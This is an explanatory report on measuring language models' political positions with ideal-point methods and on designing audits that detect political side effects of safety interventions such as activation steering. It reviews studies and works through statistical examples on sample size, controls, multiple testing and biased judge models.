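An audit should compare *θ* + *z* for each issue, because how that sum is divided between *θ* and *z* is partly arbitrary. A bill's issue shares add up to 1, so adding 0.3 to *θ* and subtracting 0.3 from every *z* leaves all the probabilities the same, and the two versions differ only in their penalty. The penalty also pulls small adjustments towards zero, so an unintended shift on one issue may disappear from the estimates unless the test has enough items about that issue to outweigh the penalty.

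## How far can ideal points of language models be trusted?

An ideal point reasonably summarizes how a language model answered one set of items in one role. It is poor evidence of the model's politics in general, because the same model can look conservative on one scale and liberal on another. A before-and-after audit avoids part of this problem by keeping the items and the role the same, but some changes in a model's positions would not move its ideal point.

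### Three scales and three rankings

Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 language models to decide real political questions. They compared the models' votes on 1,221 bills and resolutions with those of 1,327 members of Congress, their rulings on 1,749 Supreme Court cases with those of 16 justices, and their answers to 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study with those of 60,000 voters. The prompts told the models to pretend to be a member of the House, a justice or a voter. Each comparison includes 40 to 42 of the models.

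The researchers built the scale for Congress with a two-dimensional version of NOMINATE. They used a one-dimensional Bayesian item-response model for the court, with Antonin Scalia as the conservative anchor and Ruth Bader Ginsburg as the liberal one. They used principal component analysis for voters, which finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most between people. This also gives each respondent a position from left to right, though it isn't strictly an ideal-point model because it doesn't describe the probability of an answer.

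| Compared with | Most conservative models | Most liberal models |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, GPT 5.4 | Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE, Calme 3.3 3B |
| Supreme Court | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B, GPT 5.4 Mini | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Calme 3.3 3B |
| Voters | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Phi 3.5 MoE | GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B, Gemma 27B |

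GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is among the most conservative models when placed beside members of Congress and among the most liberal when placed beside voters. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE shows the opposite pattern. The models' positions as a group also change with the comparison. Beside members of Congress, they spread across the gap between the two parties on the main dimension. Beside the justices, they are all to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Beside voters, they are all on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative are only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

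These rankings could all be accurate, since they concern different questions. But some positions may be based on very few answers. When the researchers changed the verb in the voter prompt, only about 19% of the questions got a usable answer from GLM 5 Turbo under both wordings.

The language of a test can also change how models rank. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Between four and five of the ten pairwise rankings reversed when they switched from English to another language, though some of the reversed pairs were close together. They also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used 239 statements from voting advice websites and found very few differences between five European languages. The effect of language therefore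 seems to depend on the test.

### Moderate or random?

Random answers average out near the centre of the scale, so a model placed there isn't necessarily moderate. Aldahoul and colleagues found evidence of this by coding each model's answer as +1 if it matched the majority of Republicans (or Republican-appointed justices) and −1 if it matched the Democratic side, then calculating the variance. The median variance was 0.99 for court cases, which corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45. Justices vote with their own side far more consistently. For bills, the median was 0.66. The researchers also describe this as an even split, but it corresponds to about 79 to 21, so the models' votes on bills are less random than those on cases. They suggest that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative.

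Llama 3.2 1B's place at the liberal extreme is doubtful for another reason. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options for bills in the 118th Congress, the model's votes across the different orders agreed no more than chance would predict. Its place to the left of the other models on congressional bills can't reflect a stable political position if its votes depend on which option comes first.

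The researchers estimated the court scale jointly from the justices' and the models' answers, which is a further weakness. Because 305 of the 1,749 cases have no recorded votes by individual justices, only the models' answers could determine how those cases count.

### Changing the prompt

To check whether the voter results depend on the wording, Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the survey questions with five other prompts and compared the answers using Cohen's kappa:

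*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

where *p_o* is the share of answers that stay the same and *p_e* is the share that would match by chance. Agreement was about 0.7, both when they reworded the voter prompt (0.77 on average) and when they dropped the instruction to pretend (0.72). When they asked the model to answer "as an LLM", it was 0.62.

They conclude that the choice of verb has essentially no effect on the positions. That is reasonable for a broad comparison with Democrats and Republicans, but an audit needs more precision. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.7 means that 85% of answers stay the same, so about 14 of the 92 questions used in this check get a different answer. A narrow safety intervention might change fewer answers than that. The effect of rewording also varies widely between models. It barely affected GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.96, but Falcon 3's kappa was only 0.52.

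These averages cover the 33 models that took a position on at least half the questions under every prompt. The check therefore excludes some of the models that the prompt affects most, as GLM 5 Turbo, Phi 3.5 MoE and all five Gemini models fell short of that threshold. Phi 3.5 MoE, for example, usually answered when prompted to respond as a voter but seldom when prompted to respond as a language model. Few people ask a chatbot to pretend to be a voter, so its answers in that role may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

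Low agreement between prompts can also mean either that a model took fewer positions or that it switched sides, and an audit that reported only the agreement score would miss the difference. For GPT-OSS 120B, kappa between the voter prompt and the "as an LLM" prompt was only 0.31, but it rose to 0.84 on the questions where the model took a side both times, so its main change was to take fewer positions. GPT 5.4 answered nearly everything under both prompts and still had a kappa of about 0.5, so it must have switched sides on many questions.

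### Strong positions behind a moderate average

An overall position can also hide large differences between issues, so Aldahoul and colleagues scored the models on each issue separately, using a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The table shows six of the eight issues in the 2022 survey.

| | Climate | Healthcare | Immigration | Abortion | Gun control | Police |
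|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | −0.26 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.34 | −0.02 | −0.52 |
| Mistral Large | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | −0.65 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.13 | 1.45 |

Averaged over all eight issues, Phi 3.5 MoE scores 0.28, almost the same as the median voter's 0.30. But it is further left than strong Democrats on climate and further right than strong Republicans on gun control and the police. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, while only 3% are to the right of the average strong Republican.

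The issue scores are rough because each depends on only four to eight questions. On immigration, which has four, most models score exactly 0, 0.50 or 0.94. This suggests that one changed answer can move a model by about half the distance between the parties, so a developer would need many more questions per issue to detect a small shift.

Aldahoul and colleagues also measure inconsistency by coding conservative answers as +1 and liberal ones as −1 and taking the variance. The models average 0.60, about the same as strong partisans (0.61) and below the median voter (0.79). But with answers coded this way, the variance is always

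*1 − m²*

where *m* is the average answer, so it adds no information to the average. Any respondent who gives equal numbers of liberal and conservative answers scores 1, whether their opinions are mild or extreme. The issue scores are much better evidence that some models combine strong opposing positions.

### Do the scores predict what users see?

The same researchers tested whether the political differences appear in ordinary conversations. They took 1,019 political conversations that Americans had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, put the users' questions to five newer models, and had three other language models label the replies. The table gives the majority verdicts for the 883 questions with a full set of labels.

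| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |

Most of the models' replies are neutral, but on balance all the models lean left, as they do on the voter scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is one of the most conservative models on the voter scale, yet its replies lean further left than those of DeepSeek or Grok. The labels are uncertain because the average agreement between judges was only 0.38 (Cohen's kappa). Still, a shift on the voter scale may not produce a similar shift in conversation.

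Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether models with extreme measured positions influence people. In their experiment, 1,523 Americans discussed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with models chosen for their conservative or liberal scores on that topic. Models prompted to argue their side shifted participants' opinions by 10.6 percentage points more than models behaving naturally. Without that instruction, the models had no detectable effect. A change in a model's ideal point is therefore not evidence that its users' opinions will change.

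### Voting in three European parliaments

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) compared models with political parties. They collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, along with the votes of 9 to 15 parties in each country. They removed the motions' persuasive introductions and asked the models to vote for or against each proposal, with abstention as a third option for the Spanish motions. The main prompt didn't ask the model to play a role.

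To place the models on a political map, the researchers used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on economic policy and cultural issues. They used partial least squares to find which combinations of votes best predict those ratings. When they left out one party at a time, the votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the ratings. They then applied the same formula to the models' votes.

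This method isn't an ideal-point model, but as in fixed-item scoring, the language models' answers can't alter the scale. However, the formula is fitted to very few parties and may work badly for a language model that votes like none of them.

In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing parties, but the map shows this less clearly. In the Netherlands, it placed the models at about 5 to 6 on the cultural scale, near moderate or mildly traditional parties, although some of the green and left-wing parties whose votes they matched best are at 1 to 2. Noisy voting could pull the models towards the middle. Agreement could also be misleading, because a model that supports nearly every motion will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions. Reporting how often each model and party voted in favour would help rule this out.

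Chen and colleagues also found that naming the party that proposed a motion can change a model's vote. They compared the share of votes in favour with and without the party's name in the prompt. Several models, especially Llama 3 8B and the two GPT models, supported the same motion less often when the prompt named a right-wing party. An intervention against hostile language could change how a model reacts to party names without changing its view of the policies, so an audit should leave the names out.

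Paraphrasing the prompt changed some votes, particularly in smaller models, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The tested models, which include GPT-4o mini and several open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, are old or small by current standards, so their positions may not be typical of newer chatbots.

### First whether, then which way

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, address the problem of models that avoid taking sides. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social policy and collected 105 open-ended responses to each from six models: GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and versions of both they had fine-tuned to be liberal or conservative. Another language model classified each response as one of four degrees of agreement or as "prefer not to answer".

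They then fitted two item-response models. The first estimates how likely a language model is to avoid each statement. The second uses only the responses that don't avoid the statement and estimates whether they lean left or right. Each has its own *θ*, so a language model that becomes more evasive doesn't automatically appear more moderate.

| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
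|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% avoided | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% avoided | 3.5% | 12.6% |

Political fine-tuning almost eliminated avoidance in GPT-3.5. In the second stage, the original models fell between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies often mistook avoidance for political slant because they forced models to choose, and that ordinary chatbots are much less partisan than those studies claimed.

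The evidence that GPT-3.5 usually avoids taking sides is stronger than the evidence about which way it leans when it does answer. A model that takes no position on 93% of statements will usually not give users a partisan answer, and a forced-choice test can't detect this. But GPT-3.5 took a position on only about 8 of the 105 statements in a typical run, which is little evidence of its leaning. A model also isn't neutral just because it falls between deliberately liberal and deliberately conservative versions of itself.

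The item values are also uncertain. The researchers treat the responses to each statement as a sample of 630, but these come from only six models, and repeated answers from one model aren't independent. They call the work a pilot study. The two-stage design is still useful for an audit, because safety interventions may well change how often a model answers.

### Strengths and weaknesses for an audit

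An ideal point improves on a simple questionnaire score mainly by weighting the items and providing human reference points. Ideal-point models can also give a standard error, although *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) notes that many methods focus on the position and need resampling to estimate its uncertainty. In an item-response analysis of the 46 survey questions by Aldahoul and colleagues, the standard error was about 0.18 for the median voter and 0.22 for strong partisans. The test is less precise at the extremes because fewer questions separate people there. If the errors before and after an intervention were independent, the difference between two positions at the partisan end would have a standard error of about 0.31, so a shift of less than 0.6 could be chance. Using the same questions both times may reduce this error.

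Real votes pose a problem because congressional records are public and models may have learned them in training. O'Hagan and Schein asked a GPT model to place members of the 114th Senate on an ideological scale, and its answers closely matched established scores. They cite other researchers who argue that such models do more than repeat known scores, and the scattered votes on court cases suggest that models don't simply recall how one side voted. But any vote a model recalls may stay the same after an intervention, which would make the test less sensitive. Developers could check for this by separately scoring bills from after the model's training ended.

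The intervention may also change how particular items work, which exam designers call differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests for this in translated exams for language models by comparing each item with a set of anchor items. Anchors can be hard to find in political surveys. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) couldn't run a formal invariance test because no question appeared in all the surveys it combined. An audit can give both versions of a model the same questions, but one actor before the intervention and one after are far too few to estimate separate item values for each version.

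Even if every item works as intended, opposite changes can cancel out exactly. On a test with ten items on each of three issues, for example, an intervention could move a model left on immigration and equally far right on policing without changing its ideal point.

| Issue | Discrimination of each item | Conservative answers before | Conservative answers after | Change in weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
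| Immigration | 2 | 6 | 3 | −6 |
| Policing | 1 | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| Taxes | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The weighted total is 21 both before and after, so *θ* does not change, although at least nine of the model's answers do. The standard error also stays the same, so it doesn't indicate the change either. In this case a simple count of conservative answers would work better, since it rises from 13 to 16. Issue-adjusted positions like those of Gerrish and Blei could reveal both shifts.

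None of the studies described here has estimated a model's ideal point before and after a narrow safety intervention. Aldahoul and colleagues compare pretrained and chat models, which measures the combined effect of all post-training. Wachter and colleagues come closer because they score the same models with and without a specific round of fine-tuning, but that training was meant to change the models' politics. Their experiment shows that the method can detect a large, deliberate shift, but we don't know how well it detects a small, accidental one.

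## How should a before-and-after audit be designed?

An audit should compare the original model with two changed versions. The developers apply the safety intervention to one and change the other, the control, just as strongly for a purpose unrelated to safety. If answers shift more in the safety version than in the control, the content of the intervention is the likely cause. The developers should choose the questions, the main comparisons and the smallest shift they care about before seeing any results.

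The closest existing template for such an audit is *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), which measured whether fine-tuning two small models on harmful advice made them more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. The same design would suit the chatbot that insults people, whose developers want to steer it away from toxic language.

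### Choosing the questions

The developers need to test more than politics, because the other items help them interpret the political ones.

| Items | Example | Expected result after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Prompts from angry users | Fewer insults |
| Hateful claims | "Immigrants are criminals by nature" | More rejections |
| Contested political, moral and cultural questions | Immigration levels, abortion, care of elderly parents | No change |
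| Unrelated questions | Whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing | No change |

The hateful claims need their own score, because the intervention is partly meant to increase rejections of them. If the jigsaw answers shift on the political scale, something other than politics is probably affecting the scores.

The audit should balance left-worded and right-worded statements, because otherwise a model that has become more likely to agree with any statement can appear to have shifted politically. Developers should also vary which answer goes with which label. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), a large steering effect fell to about zero when the researchers reversed the answer coding.

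Items should come in mirrored pairs where possible. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered two models against flattery and tested them with users who were wrong about a fact and users who were right. Steering improved both models' scores with the mistaken users, but in three of the four comparisons it lowered their scores with the users who were right, so the models may simply have become more inclined to contradict people. Similarly, a model that starts to contradict users more often might appear to have moved left if the audit includes users who want less immigration but none who want more.

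Developers should reserve some test items until they have chosen the final version of an intervention. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering strengths that changed a behaviour without lowering the score on any of three ability tests by more than one percentage point, then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions. Of 24 settings, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 still met the limit on lost ability. The limit was strict and allowed for statistical uncertainty, so some of the failures may not be real losses. Developers face the same problem when they try ten versions of an intervention and keep the one with the smallest political shift. They chose that version partly by luck, so they need to measure its shift again on the reserved items.

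### Controls of equal strength

Pushing a model's activations in any direction can change its answers. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of storytelling, steering in a random direction moved the main outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. In the flattery experiment by Luo and colleagues, random directions produced on average 26.5% of the real direction's effect.

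The shift due to the content of the intervention is therefore what remains after subtracting the control's shift:

*[S(steered) − S(original)] − [S(control) − S(original)] = S(steered) − S(control)*

Suppose steering against toxicity moves the chatbot's political score by 0.08 and random steering moves it by 0.02. The developers can attribute 0.06 of the shift to the toxicity direction, but they should still report the full 0.08, because that is the change users will get.

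The original model's score drops out of the formula, but the developers need it to calculate the full shift and the reduction in toxicity. They should also run the original model twice to see how much the score moves when nothing has changed. Kaplan found that two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. Of 40 such comparisons, 2 were statistically significant, as expected by chance at the 5% level. If many more than 5% of an audit's same-model comparisons are significant, its margins of error are too small. Kaplan also found differences of up to 3 points between servers, so all versions should run on the same server.

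Giving the random direction the same length as the toxicity direction does not guarantee that both affect the model equally, because a model may be more sensitive to some directions than others. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted each direction until it changed the model's next-word probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount. Raj also used this kind of control, with 20 random directions for each setting. His controls had almost no average effect, while the real directions shifted the target behaviour by 12.4 percentage points. The size of the generic effect evidently varies between experiments, so the developers have to measure it on their own model with several random directions.

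Another kind of control uses the same toxic and clean texts but randomly swaps the labels within pairs before calculating the direction. This preserves the subject matter and style of the examples. However, Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of their swapped directions still had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and the most similar ones had nearly the same effect. Subtracting the effect of such a control could remove much of the shift the audit is meant to measure. It is safer to report how similar each control is to the real direction.

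If the developers fine-tune the chatbot instead of steering it, the control is a second copy trained the same way on neutral examples of the same number, format and length. When Kaplan fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on *correct* medical advice, its refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the original model's. Without this control, he could have blamed the harmful advice for a drop in refusals that ordinary fine-tuning also causes. The same person or model should write both sets of examples, since fine-tuning examples can pass on their author's political leanings. Training each version more than once, with different random starting points, shows how much the results vary between runs.

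### Varying the strength

Testing the intervention at several strengths shows whether the political shift grows as toxicity falls. In this invented example, a negative number means a shift to the left.

| Steering strength | Toxic replies | Shift with toxicity direction | Average shift with random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 14% | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
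| 2 | 8% | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 5% | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

Suppose the developers then build a second toxicity direction from politically balanced examples. At strength 3, it reduces toxic replies to 8% and differs from the control by −0.01. It should be compared with the original direction at strength 2, which also leaves 8% of replies toxic but differs from the control by −0.04. Balancing the examples has therefore removed most of the shift without making more replies toxic. Comparing both directions at strength 3 would exaggerate the benefit, because the original direction reduces toxicity further at that strength.

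Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods in this way. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No activation-steering method produced a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. The chatbot's developers should therefore also audit a version that they simply instruct to be polite.

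A real shift may not grow steadily with the strength of the intervention. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, instructed seven commercial models to adopt political personas of increasing intensity. Five of them moved less far left on economics with the most radical left-wing persona than with a milder one. Reversing the steering direction provides another check. When Luo and colleagues did this, the effect changed from 4.2 to −3.9 on their scale. If steering the chatbot towards and away from toxicity both moved its answers to the left, the shift would more likely come from general disruption than from political content in the steering direction.

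### A checklist of side effects

An intervention is specific if it changes only its target. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* divides specificity into three kinds. The last column applies their framework to the chatbot.

| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | Tests for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Quality of writing, general knowledge, mathematics |
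| Control | Behaviour closely related to the target | Positions on contested questions, refusal of harmful requests, writing about minorities |
| Robust | That related behaviour when the prompts change | The same tests in other languages and dialects, and with angry users |

Their experiment shows why the last row matters. They steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The models mostly kept their general abilities and their refusal of plainly harmful requests. But safety scores fell on prompts designed to get around the safeguards. In the largest Llama model, the score dropped from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the steering method.

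An intervention's side effects can also depend on the language. Yang and colleagues found that steering usually kept its intended effect when they switched from English to four other languages. On the smaller model, however, 11 of the 13 methods they compared reduced the relevance of replies more than they did in English. The study did not test political answers.

If the chatbot can reason before it answers, the developers should test it with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another on correct advice. The rates at which the two models turned down extra power or resources differed by 1.2 percentage points with reasoning on and by 30 points with it off. A political shift could go unnoticed in the same way until someone turned reasoning off to save money.

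### Refusals and open answers

Refusals need a separate score, because counting them as neutral can make a model that has stopped answering look moderate. Bućan and colleagues recorded each failure to answer by type and left it out of the political score. They also reported how often each model chose "neutral" before they gave it a persona. This rate ranged from 6.4% to 81.6% across models, and a model that starts at 81.6% has much more room to start taking sides than one that starts at 6.4%.

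Leaving out refusals does not reveal how the chatbot would have answered those items. Suppose right-leaning answers score 1 and left-leaning answers 0, and the steered chatbot declines 10% of the items. Its average over all items could lie anywhere in a range 0.10 wide, depending on the missing answers. Reporting both ends of that range would show whether the refusals could account for the whole shift.

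The developers should also collect open-ended answers, because a shift on a multiple-choice test may not appear in ordinary writing. Raj had a language model rate open-ended replies from 0 to 4. Steering towards flattery raised the flattery score and steering away lowered it, as on the multiple-choice test. But the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. He dropped replies that never finished, along with the other versions' replies to the same prompts, so that every comparison used the same prompts.

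A second test with different weaknesses can check the first. If the chatbot chooses between two policies in the main test, the second could score its answers to a fixed set of questions on a scale built from voters' answers. Blind comparisons by readers from both parties are another option.

### How many items?

A shift of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale means five more items in a hundred get a right-leaning or a left-leaning answer. To detect it, the developers subtract the control's score from the steered model's score on each item and average the differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such paired comparisons because they remove variation the two models share. For example, some questions get a right-leaning answer from almost any model.

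Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. With one answer per item, this happens when about a quarter of the items switch sides, in roughly equal numbers each way. For a standard deviation *s* and a shift *d*, the number of items needed is

*n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s / d]²*

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the shift. In this case

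*n = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 784*

A test with 100 items has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05 and a 95% interval of about ±0.10, which is twice the shift the developers want to find.

| Items | 95% interval | Smallest shift with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.098 | 0.14 |
| 400 | ±0.049 | 0.07 |
| 784 | ±0.035 | 0.05 |
| 3,136 | ±0.018 | 0.025 |

Doubling the precision takes four times as many items. The same calculation applies to each issue the developers analyse separately, so 100 items on immigration would reliably detect only shifts of about 0.14 or more.

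Asking each question several times and averaging the answers can reduce the number of questions needed. If half the variance of the differences comes from randomness in the answers, ten answers per question lower the requirement from 784 questions to about 430. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, because doing so changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the variation between questions.

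Repeated answers and paraphrases do not count as new questions. On one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. In Kaplan's data, correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With a threefold increase, an audit made up of paraphrases would need 2,352 statements to match 784 independent ones. Kaplan calculated his intervals by randomly resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, 10,000 times. The developers can resample the random steering directions in the same way, since a different set would have given a slightly different control.

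### False alarms and claims of no shift

If the developers test 20 issues at the 5% level and nothing has changed, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies this correction to every comparison in an evaluation, including those that a user might prefer not to report. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

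Correcting for many tests makes each one less sensitive. With 20 tests, detecting a shift at the strictest threshold would require about 1,500 items instead of 784. With only three main tests, for politics, morality and culture, it would require about 1,050. The developers can still examine single issues, but they should treat a surprising result as a reason to collect new data.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that when a result is not statistically significant, there may have been no change, or the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect one. An equivalence test can distinguish between these possibilities. The developers first decide what size of shift would be too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends making this choice in advance. They then test whether the data rule out a larger shift in either direction.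 At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies within the chosen limits.

Suppose the limits are ±0.05 and the measured shift is 0.01. With 784 items, the 90% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04, which is within the limits, so the developers can rule out a shift large enough to matter. With 100 items, the interval extends 0.08 on either side of the estimate, so the test would fail even if the measured shift were exactly zero. If the true shift is zero, the developers need about 860 items for an 80% chance of passing.

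This test covers only the average, in which opposite shifts on two issues can cancel out. The developers should therefore also report how many individual answers switched sides and compare that number with how many switch between two runs of the original model.

### When tests disagree

Results on different tests of the same behaviour can move in opposite directions, as Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages flattery while adding a flattery direction to the activations. The added direction is meant to supply the flattery so that the model learns less of it, and developers remove the direction after training. To look for side effects, they measured how the models handled harmful requests on three safety benchmarks.

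In every model, at least two benchmarks showed changes in opposite directions. At the highest steering strength, Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests more often on HarmBench (11.9%, up from 8.2%) but less often on XSTest (about 6.5%, down from 8.5%). In Qwen2.5-14B, the harm score on StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, while harmful compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge and coherence barely changed. Each result comes from a single run without a margin of error, so some of the smaller discrepancies could be chance.

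The chatbot's developers could face the same problem with two political questionnaires. Averaging the results might hide both shifts, and choosing between them afterwards would let the developers pick the one they prefer. Naming the main questionnaire in advance and reporting both results is better.

The study also shows how much the choice of comparison matters. When the researchers repeated the experiment with data that encourages hallucination, the Llama model trained on it complied with harmful requests on HarmBench 61% of the time before any steering, compared with 8% for the model trained on flattery. Steering then reduced the 61% to 22%, but much of this apparent safety gain may only have offset damage from the fine-tuning.

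### Judge models with slants of their own

A judge model that labels political replies may itself be politically biased. Kaplan expects a constant bias to cancel in a before-and-after comparison, but it can still distort the size of the shift. Suppose a share *t* of replies is right-leaning. The judge recognises a share *r* of them and wrongly labels a share *f* of all other replies as right-leaning. The share it reports is

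*f + (r − f) t*

With *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, a true fall from 40% to 30% appears in the judge's results as a fall from 38% to 31%. The measured shift is in the right direction but only seven-tenths of the true size.

Steering against toxicity could also change *r*, because a judge might recognise right-leaning replies less often once they are polite. If *r* drops from 0.8 to 0.7 while the true share of right-leaning replies stays at 40%, the reported share falls from 38% to 34%, falsely suggesting a shift to the left.

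Kaplan found that his judge caused only 2% to 16% of the random variation in a comparison, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would. But more questions do not correct for a judge that is wrong in the same way every time. Using judges from several companies helps only if they do not share a slant, and most chatbots that researchers have tested lean left.

People therefore need to label a sample of replies from each version without knowing which version produced them. The developers can then estimate *r* and *f* separately before and after the intervention. The labellers should include people from the left and the right, since they may disagree about what counts as neutral. Setting a minimum standard for the judge in advance also helps. Luo and colleagues required an F1 score of at least 0.80 against human labels, but their judge reached only 0.56. They reported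 its results as descriptive and did not base their main conclusions on them.

### Shifts that nobody thought to test

A political questionnaire cannot detect a change in how the chatbot talks about grief, animals or money. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their audit would miss any side effect outside the political scales they used.

A broad preliminary test can help developers decide where to look. Kaplan began with a small set of questions on seven kinds of behaviour. After harmful fine-tuning, the overall score showed no significant change, but the score for self-interest had worsened by about 18 percentage points. He then measured the change again with new questions about self-interest and got a more reliable estimate of 12 points. Few-shot previews and forecasts of side effects can suggest other subjects to test.

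The developers can also look for differences without naming them in advance. They could give the steered model and the control the same ordinary user prompts, then show people the paired replies and ask what differs. If several readers say the steered model gives more cautious advice about money, the developers can write items to test that. Such a search will still miss rare changes. Even if readers would notice every instance of a change and find none in 300 randomly chosen pairs, the change could still affect up to about 1% of replies.
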